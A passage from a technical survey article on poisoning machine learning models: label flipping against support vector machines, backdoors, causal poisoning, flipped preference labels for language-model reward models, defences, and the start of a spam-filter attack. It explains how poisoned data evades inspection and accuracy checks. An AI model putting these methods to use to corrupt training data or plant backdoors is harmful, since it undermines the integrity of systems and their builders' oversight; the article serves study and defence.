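# Model poisoning: backdoor, label, feature and causal attacks on machine learning models

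## What model poisoning is and how its kinds are told apart

Model poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model while someone is building or updating it. The attacker may alter the training data, interfere with the training process, or change the model's internal numbers directly. In each case, the fault remains in the model. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and disguises an input to fool it.

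Research on model poisoning began in computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known attack to 2006. That attack targeted a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. An attack on an email spam filter followed in 2008.

Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016 and lasted less than a day; several campaigns in which spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's filter; and near-identical ransomware samples uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-sharing service, which led classifiers to mislabel that ransomware family. All of these systems kept learning from data that strangers sent them. Vassilev and colleagues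 consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but they also cite evidence that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use to train models.

### How a model learns from data

Most work on poisoning concerns supervised learning. The builder collects examples, each of which pairs an input *x* (an email, a photograph, a patient's measurements) with a label *y*, the right answer (spam, stop sign, malignant). The model is a function *f* with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and written θ. A simple spam filter may have one weight per word, a large language model has billions. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each wrong or hesitant answer, and training searches for the parameters with the smallest total penalty. In the standard form that Barreno, Nelson and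 colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give for this search (with θ written in), the learner computes

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell(y, f_\theta(x)) + \lambda\rho(\theta)$$

The last term charges the model for complexity, so that it does not merely memorise its examples.

The training loss adds one penalty per example, regardless of where the example came from. Each example, legitimate or malicious, pulls the parameters towards values that reduce its own penalty. Training settles where these pulls balance, so adding examples changes where it settles.

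The effect of planted data is easy to calculate for a model with a single parameter. If the loss is the squared distance between the parameter and each training value, the best fit is the average. Adding one planted value *v* to *n* honest values with average *m* shifts the fit by (*v* − *m*)/(*n* + 1). With 99 honest values, an attacker who wants to shift the fit by 1 must plant a value 100 away from *m*. Controlling one per cent of the data is therefore enough for a shift of any size, provided nobody checks for absurd values. If someone discards every value more than 5 away from *m*, the same one per cent can shift the fit by at most 0.05, and the attacker needs many more examples to shift it by 1. Real models are far more complicated, but their attackers face a similar trade-off between how much data they control and how unusual each example looks.

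Training also assumes that the training examples and the inputs the model will meet later come from the same distribution, which Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption. An attacker with some control over either can break this assumption. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 theorem by Kearns and Li on how little control can be enough. If the builder tolerates an error rate of ε and the attacker fully controls a fraction β of the training examples, the attacker can generally prevent the learner from succeeding when β ≥ ε/(1 + ε). This threshold falls with the tolerated error, from about 9.1 per cent of the data for a 10 per cent error to just under 1 per cent for a 1 per cent error. It is a worst-case bound in one mathematical model of learning, and Barreno and colleagues caution that not every learning system fits that model.

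How an attacker gets such control depends on who does the training. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes three settings. In the first, a builder trains a model from scratch on data from outside sources. In the second, a builder downloads a pretrained model and fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller dataset). In the third, a customer without enough computing power hands the training to a contractor. A malicious contractor can alter any part of the training, and the customer can only test the finished model on held-back examples.

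### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An attacker who works through data cannot set the parameters. The attacker chooses examples and has to anticipate what training will make of them. Cinà and colleagues write this as one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}, \theta)$$

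The part on the right describes ordinary training. 𝒟 is the clean data, 𝒟ₚ is the set of examples the attacker controls, and δ is the attacker's change to them. The learner minimises its loss on the two sets together to get θ\*. The part on the left describes how the attacker chooses δ from the set Δ of permitted changes, picking the one that makes the trained model do worst on a set 𝒱 of clean validation examples. Δ might, for instance, only include changes that shift each pixel of an image by no more than a barely visible amount.

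Changing the attacker's objective gives other kinds of attack. A targeted attack makes the model fail on a few chosen inputs 𝒱ₜ. The attacker minimises *L*(𝒱, θ\*) + *L*(𝒱ₜ, θ\*), where the inputs in 𝒱ₜ are labelled with the answers that the attacker wants. The first term keeps the model accurate on other inputs. A backdoor attack has the same objective, but the inputs in 𝒱ₜ also contain a trigger, a pattern that the attacker will later use to set off the failure. Targeted and backdoor attacks are much harder to notice than attacks on general accuracy because they barely interfere with the learner's objective, whereas an attack on general accuracy tries to raise the same loss that the learner is minimising.

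Each poison example pairs a changed input *x* + δ with a label *y*′. The attack is called dirty-label if *y*′ differs from the true label and clean-label if it matches it.

Exact solutions are mostly impractical. Evaluating one candidate δ properly means retraining the model. Even the smaller problem of choosing the best labels to flip is NP-hard (no known method solves large cases efficiently), as Cinà and colleagues report from work by Xiao and colleagues. Researchers therefore approximate, either by tracing the gradient back through the training run or by crafting the poison against a substitute model and hoping it also works on the real one. In many backdoor attacks, the attacker skips the optimisation, picks a pattern, pastes it onto some training images and relabels them. This takes little computing power, but the attack may be less effective and easier to spot.

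When Cinà and colleagues wrote, it was still unclear whether availability poisoning could seriously degrade large neural networks in practice. The published attacks needed to perturb a high fraction of the training set, which few real attackers could do.

### How researchers have classified the attacks

Barreno and colleagues, who published a first version of their scheme in 2006, sort attacks along three axes. The first is influence, which separates causative attacks, which use control over training data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit mistakes the trained model already makes. The second is the type of damage. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system (a false negative), while an availability attack makes the system block so many harmless things (false positives) that it is of little use. The third is specificity, which ranges from one particular input to a broad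 class of inputs. The axes are independent, so they give at least eight classes of attack.

Barreno and colleagues illustrate a causative integrity attack with a spammer who plans to send the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends a harmless message with the same words in another order, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at which words occur cannot distinguish the two, so if it retrains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, the advertisement is more likely to get through. They also describe the contest between defender and attacker as a game. The defender commits to a learning procedure, the attacker then chooses how to generate the training data and the later inputs, and the resulting errors determine each side's losses or gains.

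Cinà and colleagues cover only training-time attacks and divide them by effect into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning. In their example, a classifier separates stop signs from speed-limit signs with a line. Indiscriminate poisoning rotates the line, so that the model misreads stop signs in general. Targeted poisoning bends the line around a single stop sign, so that the model misreads that sign. With backdoor poisoning, the model still classifies ordinary signs correctly but reads any stop sign with the trigger as a speed-limit sign.

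The words "integrity" and "availability" changed meaning between these two papers. A poisoned mail filter might block one competitor's message and handle all other mail correctly. Barreno and colleagues would call this a targeted availability attack, because the error is a false positive. Cinà and colleagues, and NIST, would call it an integrity violation, because the system works normally for everyone else and errs only where the attacker wants. By their definitions, an availability attack makes a model worse on inputs in general. The later definitions apply below, but the older papers use the earlier ones.

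NIST's taxonomy has four classes of poisoning: availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues credit the framework of Cinà and colleagues as their inspiration, and the first three classes match it closely. Those three differ in what goes wrong, but model poisoning is defined by the attacker's control of the model and its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues say it can produce any of the other three results, and their index lists it under availability violations, integrity violations and supply-chain attacks, with a separate identifier for each.

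### Two meanings of "model poisoning"

NIST uses the term narrowly, but outside the research literature it tends to cover much more. Dreadnode's security documentation page *Model Poisoning* includes wrong labels, injected features and backdoors. InfoQ's article *Understanding ML Model Poisoning* is about poisoned training data, and Bitdefender's *What is AI Poisoning* treats "AI model poisoning" as another name for training data poisoning. Bitdefender also cites the list of top risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a web security foundation, which has a single entry for "Data and Model Poisoning". Conversely, an open textbook from eCampusOntario counts altering a model's weights as a form of *data* poisoning.

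Model poisoning here has the broad sense of any attack that corrupts a trained model, whether through its data, its training or its weights. Weight poisoning is a direct change to the parameters, or to the updates that a server combines to produce them. An attacker with full access to the weights can choose θ directly, and so no longer needs the inner level of the two-level problem, which anticipates training. Partial access is more common, especially in federated learning, where many participants send updates to a shared model and some may send false ones.

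Model poisoning and data poisoning are less distinct than their names suggest. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) cites proofs that tampering with gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, is equivalent to tampering with data in convex settings, where training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Neural networks do not meet that condition, and the paper treats the extent of the possible harm to them as an open question.

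### Label, feature, backdoor and causal poisoning

Label poisoning changes the labels of training examples but not their inputs. For example, someone with write access to a cancer dataset might change the diagnosis of some malignant tumours to "benign". The model then learns to associate correct measurements with the wrong diagnosis.

In feature poisoning, the attacker changes or adds inputs, while the labels stay correct or are outside the attacker's control. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit files to a threat-intelligence service, but antivirus signatures or other external methods supply the labels, as happened with the ransomware variants on VirusTotal. NIST's nearest term is clean-label poisoning, which has its own identifier in the index and is listed there under both availability and integrity violations. Vassilev and colleagues define it as poisoning in which the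 attacker does not control the labels of the poisoned examples, a restriction they call "label limit".

Backdoor poisoning trains a model to fail only when its input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger can be a physical object as well as a digital mark. Wenger and colleagues poisoned face-recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers (work discussed by both Cinà and colleagues and Vassilev and colleagues). The systems work as usual for a person not wearing the accessory.

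Causal poisoning corrupts data so that a model learns a wrong cause-and-effect relation, or a wrong size of effect. A predictive model estimates which things usually occur together. A causal model has the harder task of estimating what would happen if somebody intervened. For example, a falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down does not cause it. Suppose analysts estimate a drug's benefit from hospital records, and an attacker removes the files of treated patients who recovered. The drug then looks useless, even though every remaining record is true. In *Deception by Omission*, Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023) designed attacks of this type, which withhold part of the true data to steer the causal structure that an algorithm infers from the rest.

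These four names do not lie on one scale. Label and feature say what the attacker changes. Backdoor says when the failure appears, and causal says what the model has learned wrongly. An attack can therefore belong to two kinds at once, and some attacks fit only one of the four although they touch both labels and inputs:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Where the failure appears | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
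| Malignant tumours relabelled as benign | Labels | On tumours in general | Label |
| Ransomware variants uploaded to a shared service | Inputs | On one ransomware family | Feature |
| Patch added to training images, labels switched | Inputs and labels | Only on images with the patch | Backdoor |
| Patch added to training images, labels left correct | Inputs | Only on images with the patch | Feature and backdoor |
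| Trigger planted through tampered updates | Weights | Only on inputs with the trigger | Backdoor, by weight poisoning |
| True records withheld | Which records the learner sees | In the inferred causes | Causal |

Other writers treat some of these questions separately. The eCampusOntario textbook distinguishes forms of tampering (labels alone, or features and labels together) from the division into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* lists label flipping and feature-space attacks as separate families of algorithm, alongside methods such as two-level optimisation.

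### The status of "causal poisoning"

No published taxonomy seems to use exactly these four kinds. The closest is in *Data Poisoning Attacks in the Training Phase of Machine Learning Models*, a review by Srivastava, Kaushik and colleagues for a Dublin conference in December 2024. They sort seventeen attacks into label manipulation, data injection, feature space manipulation and relationship manipulation. Backdoors are one of seven attacks under data injection. Clean-label attacks are under label manipulation, although they don't change the labels. The only attack under relationship manipulation is what they call causal poisoning, which alters correlations between data points to mislead causal inference models.

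The term exists in print, but with little support. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate it with breast cancer data in which the attacker changes the correlation between cell texture and malignancy. This is too broad as a definition, because flipping a few diagnoses at random also changes that correlation, as does nearly every other attack in their list. The example also contains no causal model that could go wrong. They cite *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (2024) for the term, but this position paper by Improta on AI code generators has little to do with cause and effect. It proposes an attack that replaces clean code snippets with equivalent but vulnerable ones. The review also counts a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle as a case of poisoning, although it is an evasion attack.

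*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes an attack that is related to causal poisoning but better tested. It creates or removes statistical dependence between two features in a generative model's output. The experiments used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and Recipe1M, a dataset of recipes. In five of six combinations of dataset, model and feature pair, the clean model's output showed almost no dependence between the two features, and poisoning increased it. In the sixth, olive oil and eggs appeared together less often than chance would predict in the clean model's output, and the attack weakened that tendency. The attack changes which features appear together, whether or not one causes the other. It counts as causal poisoning only if someone draws causal conclusions from the corrupted output.

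"Causative" is easily confused with "causal". The term comes from Barreno and colleagues, covers any attack through training data, and has nothing to do with causal inference. Later, *Security Matters* (2018) uses it for both ordinary poisoning and trojan attacks, which retrain an existing model to respond to a trigger. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (2020) uses it for both tampered labels and planted features. A flipped label is therefore a causative attack, but it is causal poisoning only when the model trained on it estimates causes.

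### Measuring an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of untampered test inputs that a model gets right. Availability attacks aim to lower it. Most other attacks aim to leave it unchanged, so the more important measure for them is the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted or triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate should exclude inputs that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, because correct answers on them would look like successes. It should also be compared with the rate for an unpoisoned model, which will misclassify some of the same inputs anyway.

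A targeted attack can have a success rate of 100 per cent and barely affect clean accuracy. If its only target is one image in a test set of 10,000, success on that image lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Neither figure suits causal poisoning well, because a model can predict accurately and still be wrong about what causes what. Natural measures for causal poisoning are the number of false or missing causal links and the difference between the estimated and true effects.

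One measure of the attacker's effort is the poisoning rate, the share of training examples the attacker controls. Cinà and colleagues call rates up to 10 per cent small and rates up to 30 per cent medium, thresholds that suit laboratory datasets better than data from the whole web. Another measure is the poison count, the absolute number of such examples. Five hundred poisoned examples are 1 per cent of a set of 50,000 but 0.01 per cent of a set of five million. A larger training set therefore protects a model only if the attack's success depends on the rate rather than the count.

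Stealth is an attack's ability to pass three separate checks, and an attack may pass one and fail another. The first check is inspection of the data, by people or by software that looks for outliers. Anyone qualified to relabel the examples can spot flipped labels. Clean-label attacks can get past human reviewers, though Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned data to work. Automatic filters work better when poisoned data makes up a relatively large share of the dataset, but they can fail even on known types of attack. Severi and colleagues found two such filters ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

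The second check is to monitor the model's accuracy. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this usually exposes availability attacks because they cause a large drop in accuracy. It does little to detect targeted attacks or backdoors, which are designed to preserve accuracy on clean data.

The remaining check is to inspect the trained model. Analysts may try to reconstruct a hidden trigger, or train a second model to recognise poisoned ones, which can mean training thousands of models for comparison. These methods generally assume that the trigger has a fixed pattern. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

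Not everyone can run all three checks. A customer who has outsourced training never sees the data the contractor really used, and someone who reaches a model only through an online service does not see its weights. Even an auditor with full access to the data can miss an attack. Koyuncu and colleagues designed theirs for datasets whose source signs them cryptographically, which lets an auditor verify that the data is genuine. Every record the auditor sees passes because it is genuine, so the auditor would have to notice that others are missing.

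## Flipped labels in a training set

Label poisoning is the simplest of the four kinds to carry out, because the attacker only has to change labels. In collaborative spam filtering, where users' reports supply the labels, a spammer can do this without breaking into the system, by opening an account and reporting messages wrongly. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) also cites PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, as a system that may ask users to check its classifications and then learn from their replies.

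### Random, one-sided and concentrated flips

Let *h*(*x*) be the true chance that an input *x* belongs to class 1. An ideal classifier answers "class 1" wherever *h*(*x*) is above one half. Suppose an attacker flips each class 1 label with probability *a* and each class 0 label with probability *b*. The chance of seeing label 1 on *x* in the poisoned data is then

$$\tilde h(x) = (1-a)\,h(x) + b\,(1-h(x))$$

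If the attacker flips 30 per cent of all labels at random, *a* and *b* are both 0.3 and the observed chance is 0.4*h* + 0.3. This still crosses one half at *h* = 0.5, so a learner with unlimited data, free to fit any function, would end up with the same classifier as before. The same is true of any random flipping rate below 50 per cent. Above 50 per cent, the classifier reverses every answer.

If the attacker flips 30 per cent of the class 1 labels and no others, the observed chance of class 1 is 0.7*h*, which reaches one half only at *h* = 0.714. The classifier now gives the wrong answer for every input with *h* between 0.5 and 0.714. It still classifies clear cases correctly, because a tumour with a 99 per cent chance of being malignant, for example, is still labelled "malignant" 69 per cent of the time. One-sided flipping at this rate therefore also does little harm to an ideal learner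 if few inputs are ambiguous.

An attacker can cause more error with each flipped label by choosing which labels to flip. Suppose a group of near-identical inputs all belong to class 1 and make up 10 per cent of the data. Flipping just over half of their labels, or about 5 per cent of the whole dataset, makes class 0 the majority label in that group, so the ideal classifier gets the entire group wrong. The resulting error is about twice the share of labels flipped. The same number of flips scattered at random would not have increased its error. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues quote a result from learning theory with the same factor of two, a worst-case lower bound of 2η on the test error when an adversary flips a fraction η of the labels.

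### Chosen flips against support vector machines

Much of the early work on label flipping attacked support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM computes a score *f*(*x*) for each input and uses its sign as the predicted class, with labels *y* written as +1 and −1. Training maximizes the gap between the classes while penalizing each example inside the gap or on the wrong side with a "hinge loss" of max(0, 1 − *y f*(*x*)). The boundary is flat with a linear kernel, but a radial basis function (RBF) kernel lets it curve around small groups of examples, because each prediction then depends mostly on nearby training examples.

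In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) tested both random and chosen label flips. To choose flips, the attacker generates many candidate sets, trains an SVM on each and keeps the set that causes the highest error. The attacker is more likely to flip examples that an SVM trained on the original labels classifies confidently, and coordinates the flips in the two classes to rotate the decision boundary.

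Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, replaced this trial and error with an optimisation, which they called ALFA. Let *S* be the clean training set, *S*′ the same examples with some labels flipped, and *f<sub>S</sub>* and *f<sub>S′</sub>* the SVMs trained on each. The attacker solves

$$\min_{S'} \; g(S', f_{S'}) - g(S', f_S), \qquad g(B,f) = \gamma \sum_{(x,y)\in B} V(y, f(x)) + \lVert f \rVert^2$$

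where *V* is the hinge loss, γ sets its weight and the last term charges for complexity. The first *g* is small when the new SVM can learn the flipped labels easily. The second is large when the clean SVM would consider the same labels badly wrong. The attacker is therefore looking for mistakes that agree with each other, so that they add up to a plausible but false boundary.

To solve this, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert give every example a copy with the opposite label, and a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the copy counts. They alternate between training the SVM on the weighted examples and adjusting the weights, which usually settles within ten rounds. Then they flip the labels whose copies have the largest weights, up to a fixed budget. For 300 examples this took about three seconds. They also tried to find the best 20 flips out of 300 by checking all of the more than 7 × 10<sup>30</sup>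 combinations, but gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

They compared ALFA with three simpler rules on ten public datasets: flipping at random, flipping the examples nearest the boundary, and flipping those furthest from it. Each test set held equal numbers of both classes, so an error of 50 per cent is no better than guessing. They measured what share of the labels an attacker must flip to push the SVM that far. Averaging their results over the ten datasets, for training sets of 200 examples, gives:

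| Kernel | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 41.6% | 70.8% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
| RBF | 26.9% | 62.9% | 17.2% | 11.0% |

The choice of which labels to flip clearly matters, but optimising that choice makes little difference with a linear kernel. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert write that ALFA needs fewer flips than the other strategies with either kernel, yet in their results for the linear kernel at this size, another rule needed fewer flips than ALFA on five of the ten datasets. An attacker facing a linear SVM can just flip the most obvious examples. The optimisation is worthwhile against the RBF kernel, where it needs about a third fewer flips than furthest-first.

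On the covtype dataset, ALFA reached 50 per cent error by flipping only 2.2 per cent of the labels, but the plotted error for that SVM starts at 35 per cent or more, so the attack raised it by at most 15 percentage points. The effect is clearer on an artificial two-dimensional problem where the RBF SVM started with an error of 3.2 per cent. Flipping 20 labels out of 100 with ALFA raised the error to 32.4 per cent, while 20 random flips hardly changed it.

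Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later repeated the comparison on five datasets with 500 training examples each, tuning the SVMs beforehand. They reported that with 20 per cent of the labels flipped, their four optimised attacks raised the error to close to 50 per cent, while the simple rules hardly reached 30 per cent. The most damaging attack built up clusters of flipped labels that reinforced each other, but took much more computing time than the others.

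These results partly explain a remark in NIST's taxonomy that label flipping may require a large percentage of poisoned examples to mount an availability attack. NIST is describing the simple version, in which the attacker doesn't know the model. The SVM attackers above knew the training data and the learning algorithm exactly. That assumption favors the attacker, but the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that Zhao and colleagues flipped labels effectively against linear models they could not inspect.

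### Why real models suffer more than the ideal one

Randomly flipping about 30 per cent of labels reduced the average RBF SVM to guessing, even though flips at that rate do no harm in the ideal case. One reason is that real learners have few examples of any given kind of input over which to average out the noise. Suppose a model labels an input by majority vote among its *n* nearest training examples, which all truly belong to class 1, and an attacker has flipped 30 per cent of labels at random. With one neighbour, the model is wrong 30 per cent of the time. With 5 neighbours it is wrong 16 per cent of the time, and with 25 it is wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

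A flexible model averages over fewer examples, because it lets each one influence its own small region. The SVM results fit this explanation. On the seismic dataset, the RBF SVM was reduced to guessing when random flips changed 11.0 per cent of the labels in a training set of 100 examples, and 29.3 per cent in a set of 300. ALFA needed to flip 4.3 per cent of the labels in the smaller set and 9.6 per cent in the larger. Extra data made much less difference to the linear SVM, for which ALFA needed 25.5 per cent and 28.1 per cent.

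The linear SVM has a different weakness, which comes from its hinge loss. A correctly labeled example with a score of 5 is far on the correct side of the boundary, so it has no loss and does not affect the boundary. Flipping its label raises its loss to 6, whereas flipping an example with a score of 0.2 raises its loss only from 0.8 to 1.2. This is why furthest-first works well against linear SVMs and nearest-first works badly. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a proof by Manwani and Sastry that the hinge loss is not robust even to uniform random noise, which means that an SVM trained on such labels can make more errors than one trained on clean labels.

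Methods designed for random noise may not help against an attacker. Biggio and colleagues proposed an SVM that assumes each label has a fixed probability of having been flipped and corrects its kernel accordingly, which spreads influence over more of the training examples. When Xiao, Xiao and Eckert attacked it, it resisted random flips, but ALFA still degraded it badly. Limiting the influence of any single input on the model, a common recommendation against poisoned inputs, did not help either. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues point out that an attacker who only flips labels does not make inputs extreme, and that a curved boundary may be easier to bend.

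### Other learning algorithms

*Data poisoning attacks against machine learning algorithms* (Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar, 2022) tested random and distance-based label flips against six classical algorithms: SVMs, logistic regression, random forests, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and a classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent. The study varied the amount of poisoned data in four datasets (spam, botnets, malware and cancer) and tracked accuracy and two related scores. Some algorithms were more robust than others on almost all the datasets, but each algorithm's behaviour depended heavily on the data. ALFA's results against SVMs also varied by dataset. With 200 training examples, it had to flip 7.1 per cent of labels to ruin the RBF SVM on one sensor dataset and 22.3 per cent on a set of satellite images. A poisoning rate that is safe on one dataset may therefore not be safe on another.

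More recent work also covers neural networks. *BadLabel* (2023) designed flips for deep networks that sort images into many classes, on the grounds that earlier attacks had focused on simple two-class models. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) compared ten models, including four neural networks and several methods based on decision trees, on malware data at different flipping rates.

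### Targeted flips and the chance of getting caught

An attacker can also flip labels to carry out a targeted attack, which NIST calls effective. In NIST's description, the attacker inserts several mislabeled examples similar to the target, and the model learns the wrong label. Researchers have mostly studied targeted attacks in which the attacker can't control the labels, because having that control makes the attack so easy.

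The inputs of a flipped example are genuine, so a reviewer who looks only at the inputs finds nothing odd. Rechecking the labels easily exposes a large attack wherever experts can agree on the right answer. If an attacker has flipped 10 per cent of the labels, an expert who rechecks 50 random examples has a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one flip. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, considers easy detection one of the main shortcomings of label flipping, and suggests that an attacker might do better by flipping only labels whose change is not obvious. A small targeted attack is also much harder to find by rechecking. If an attacker flips five labels in a dataset of 50,000, an expert who rechecks 500 random examples has about a 5 per cent chance of finding any of them.

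Accuracy monitoring also catches large attacks but misses small ones, and it requires trustworthy test labels. Builders often set aside part of the collected data for testing. If the attacker flipped labels before that split, the test set contains the same mistakes, and a model that has learned the false boundary may score well. Inspecting the trained model helps little because there is no trigger to reconstruct.

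### Cleaning labels with nearest neighbours

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) presents a defence that repairs suspicious labels before training. For each training example, it finds the *k* most similar examples. If the share of these neighbours with the most common label is at least a threshold η, the defence gives the example that label. The idea is that damaging flips tend to lie far from the decision boundary, where nearly all the neighbours have the correct label, so relabelling reverses the flip.

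To test the defence, they first built an attack of their own. It tries flipping each remaining label in turn, retraining the model each time and measuring the loss on separate data. It keeps the most harmful flip, then repeats the process. Choosing 20 flips from 100 examples this way requires training 1,810 models. Against a linear classifier with the hinge loss, flipping 20 per cent of the labels multiplied the average error by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten digits (ones against sevens) and 4.5 on spam. With the defence in place, the error was close to that of a model trained on clean labels for the cancer and spam data, and only slightly higher for the digits.

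The defence slightly degrades the model when there is no attack, because it also relabels some genuine examples where the classes overlap. It works better with a low threshold, which repairs more flips but does slightly more damage when there is no attack. Paudice and colleagues chose *k* using a validation set that the attacker could not tamper with. They think many builders could curate a small one, but some could not.

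A more serious limit is that the defence assumes most neighbours are honest. Suppose an attacker flips six labels in an isolated cluster of ten class 1 examples. With *k* = 9 and a threshold of one half, each honest example has six flipped neighbours out of nine, so the defence changes its label to class 0. Each flipped example has five flipped neighbours and keeps its false label, so the cluster ends up with ten wrong labels instead of six. Paudice and colleagues left attackers who coordinate their flips, or who try to avoid detection, to future work. Their experiments used training sets of 100 examples and a linear model, so they are weak evidence about large neural networks.

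### Certifying individual predictions

Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, used a different approach that gives a guarantee for each prediction. The builder randomly flips each training label with probability *q*, trains a model on the result, and repeats this many times with new flips. The models then vote on each input. A larger margin in the vote means the prediction can withstand more hostile flips, as Rosenfeld explains in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020).

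The guarantee works because the added noise hides most of what the attacker did. Take a label that the attacker changed from "malignant" to "benign". After the random flipping it reads "malignant" with probability *q*, whereas without the attack it would have done so with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* is close to one half, the two cases are almost indistinguishable, and the vote cannot depend much on which of them is true. For two classes, let *p* be the share of all possible noisy models that vote for the winner. A standard bound from information theory shows that *r* changed labels cannot overturn the vote if

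$$r < \frac{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

With *q* = 0.3 and 99 per cent of the vote, the right-hand side is 4.8, so the prediction is safe against any four flips. With *q* = 0.4 and the same vote, the guarantee rises to 19 flips. However, 40 per cent of the labels the models train on are then wrong, which lowers accuracy and makes a 99 per cent vote less likely. The builder can also apply the method to data that may already be poisoned. A guarantee of four flips then means that an attacker who changed up to four labels did not change this prediction.

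The guarantee covers few flips compared with the attacks above, which flipped up to 60 of 200 labels. It also covers only label changes, and a prediction it guarantees to be stable can still be wrong. Smoothing is therefore more useful against a few targeted flips, which audits and accuracy monitoring tend to miss, than against an attacker who controls a fifth of the dataset.

### Flipped preference labels in language models

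Developers often fine-tune language models on preference labels. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*, usually assuming that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. To poison this data, an attacker only has to switch which answer is marked as better, without changing either text.

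The earlier arithmetic also applies to preferences. Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer A to B, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If an attacker flips 30 per cent of all preferences at random, A wins only 66 per cent of the comparisons in the data. The reward model still ranks A first, but the gap shrinks to about 0.66.

Flipping labels in only one direction can reverse the ranking of two kinds of answer. Suppose annotators prefer a short answer to a long one 60 per cent of the time on medical questions, and the attacker flips 30 per cent of the comparisons that the short answer won. Short answers now win 42 per cent of the time, and a reward model that fits the data will favour long ones. If these medical comparisons make up 2 per cent of the dataset, the attacker has changed only 0.36 per cent of all labels. This is again an ideal case, because a real reward model shares its parameters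 across all topics. Honest labels elsewhere might weaken the effect, or the preference for long answers might spread beyond medicine.

Relabelling is less effective here than with tumours or spam. Honest annotators often disagree about which answer is better, so a second label that contradicts the first is weak evidence that the first was flipped. An auditor would have to compare disagreement rates across annotators or topics and look for errors in the same direction. Nearest-neighbour cleaning is also less reliable, because honest annotators may give similar pairs of answers different labels. Smoothing would require the developer to train many reward models on differently flipped data, which takes more compute as the model gets larger.

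## Feature poisoning of a spam filter and a support vector machine

An attacker who cannot influence the labels can still choose the content of the examples. Spam filters are an easy target because anyone can send mail to the people whose messages train the filter. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, such as every week, on all the mail it receives. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over its headers, and every attack message enters the training set labelled as spam.

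That label is correct because the messages really are spam, so a person checking labels by hand would not change it. The attacker fills the rest of the text with words that normally appear in legitimate mail. After retraining, the filter treats those words as signs of spam and starts to hide mail that people want. A spammer benefits if users get so annoyed that they switch the filter off. A company could use the same method to keep a customer from seeing a competitor's bid.

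### How five messages change a word's score

SpamBayes gives each word *w* a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

$$P(w) = \frac{N_h\, n_s}{N_h\, n_s + N_s\, n_h}$$

Here *N<sub>s</sub>* and *N<sub>h</sub>* are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and *n<sub>s</sub>* and *n<sub>h</sub>* are the numbers of each that contain the word. If the two classes are the same size, the score is the share of messages containing the word that are spam.

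Suppose the training set has 100 messages of each class, and the attacker adds five spam messages that contain both a rare word and a common one:

| Word | Spam with the word | Legitimate mail with the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0, then 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Common | 5, then 10 | 60 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

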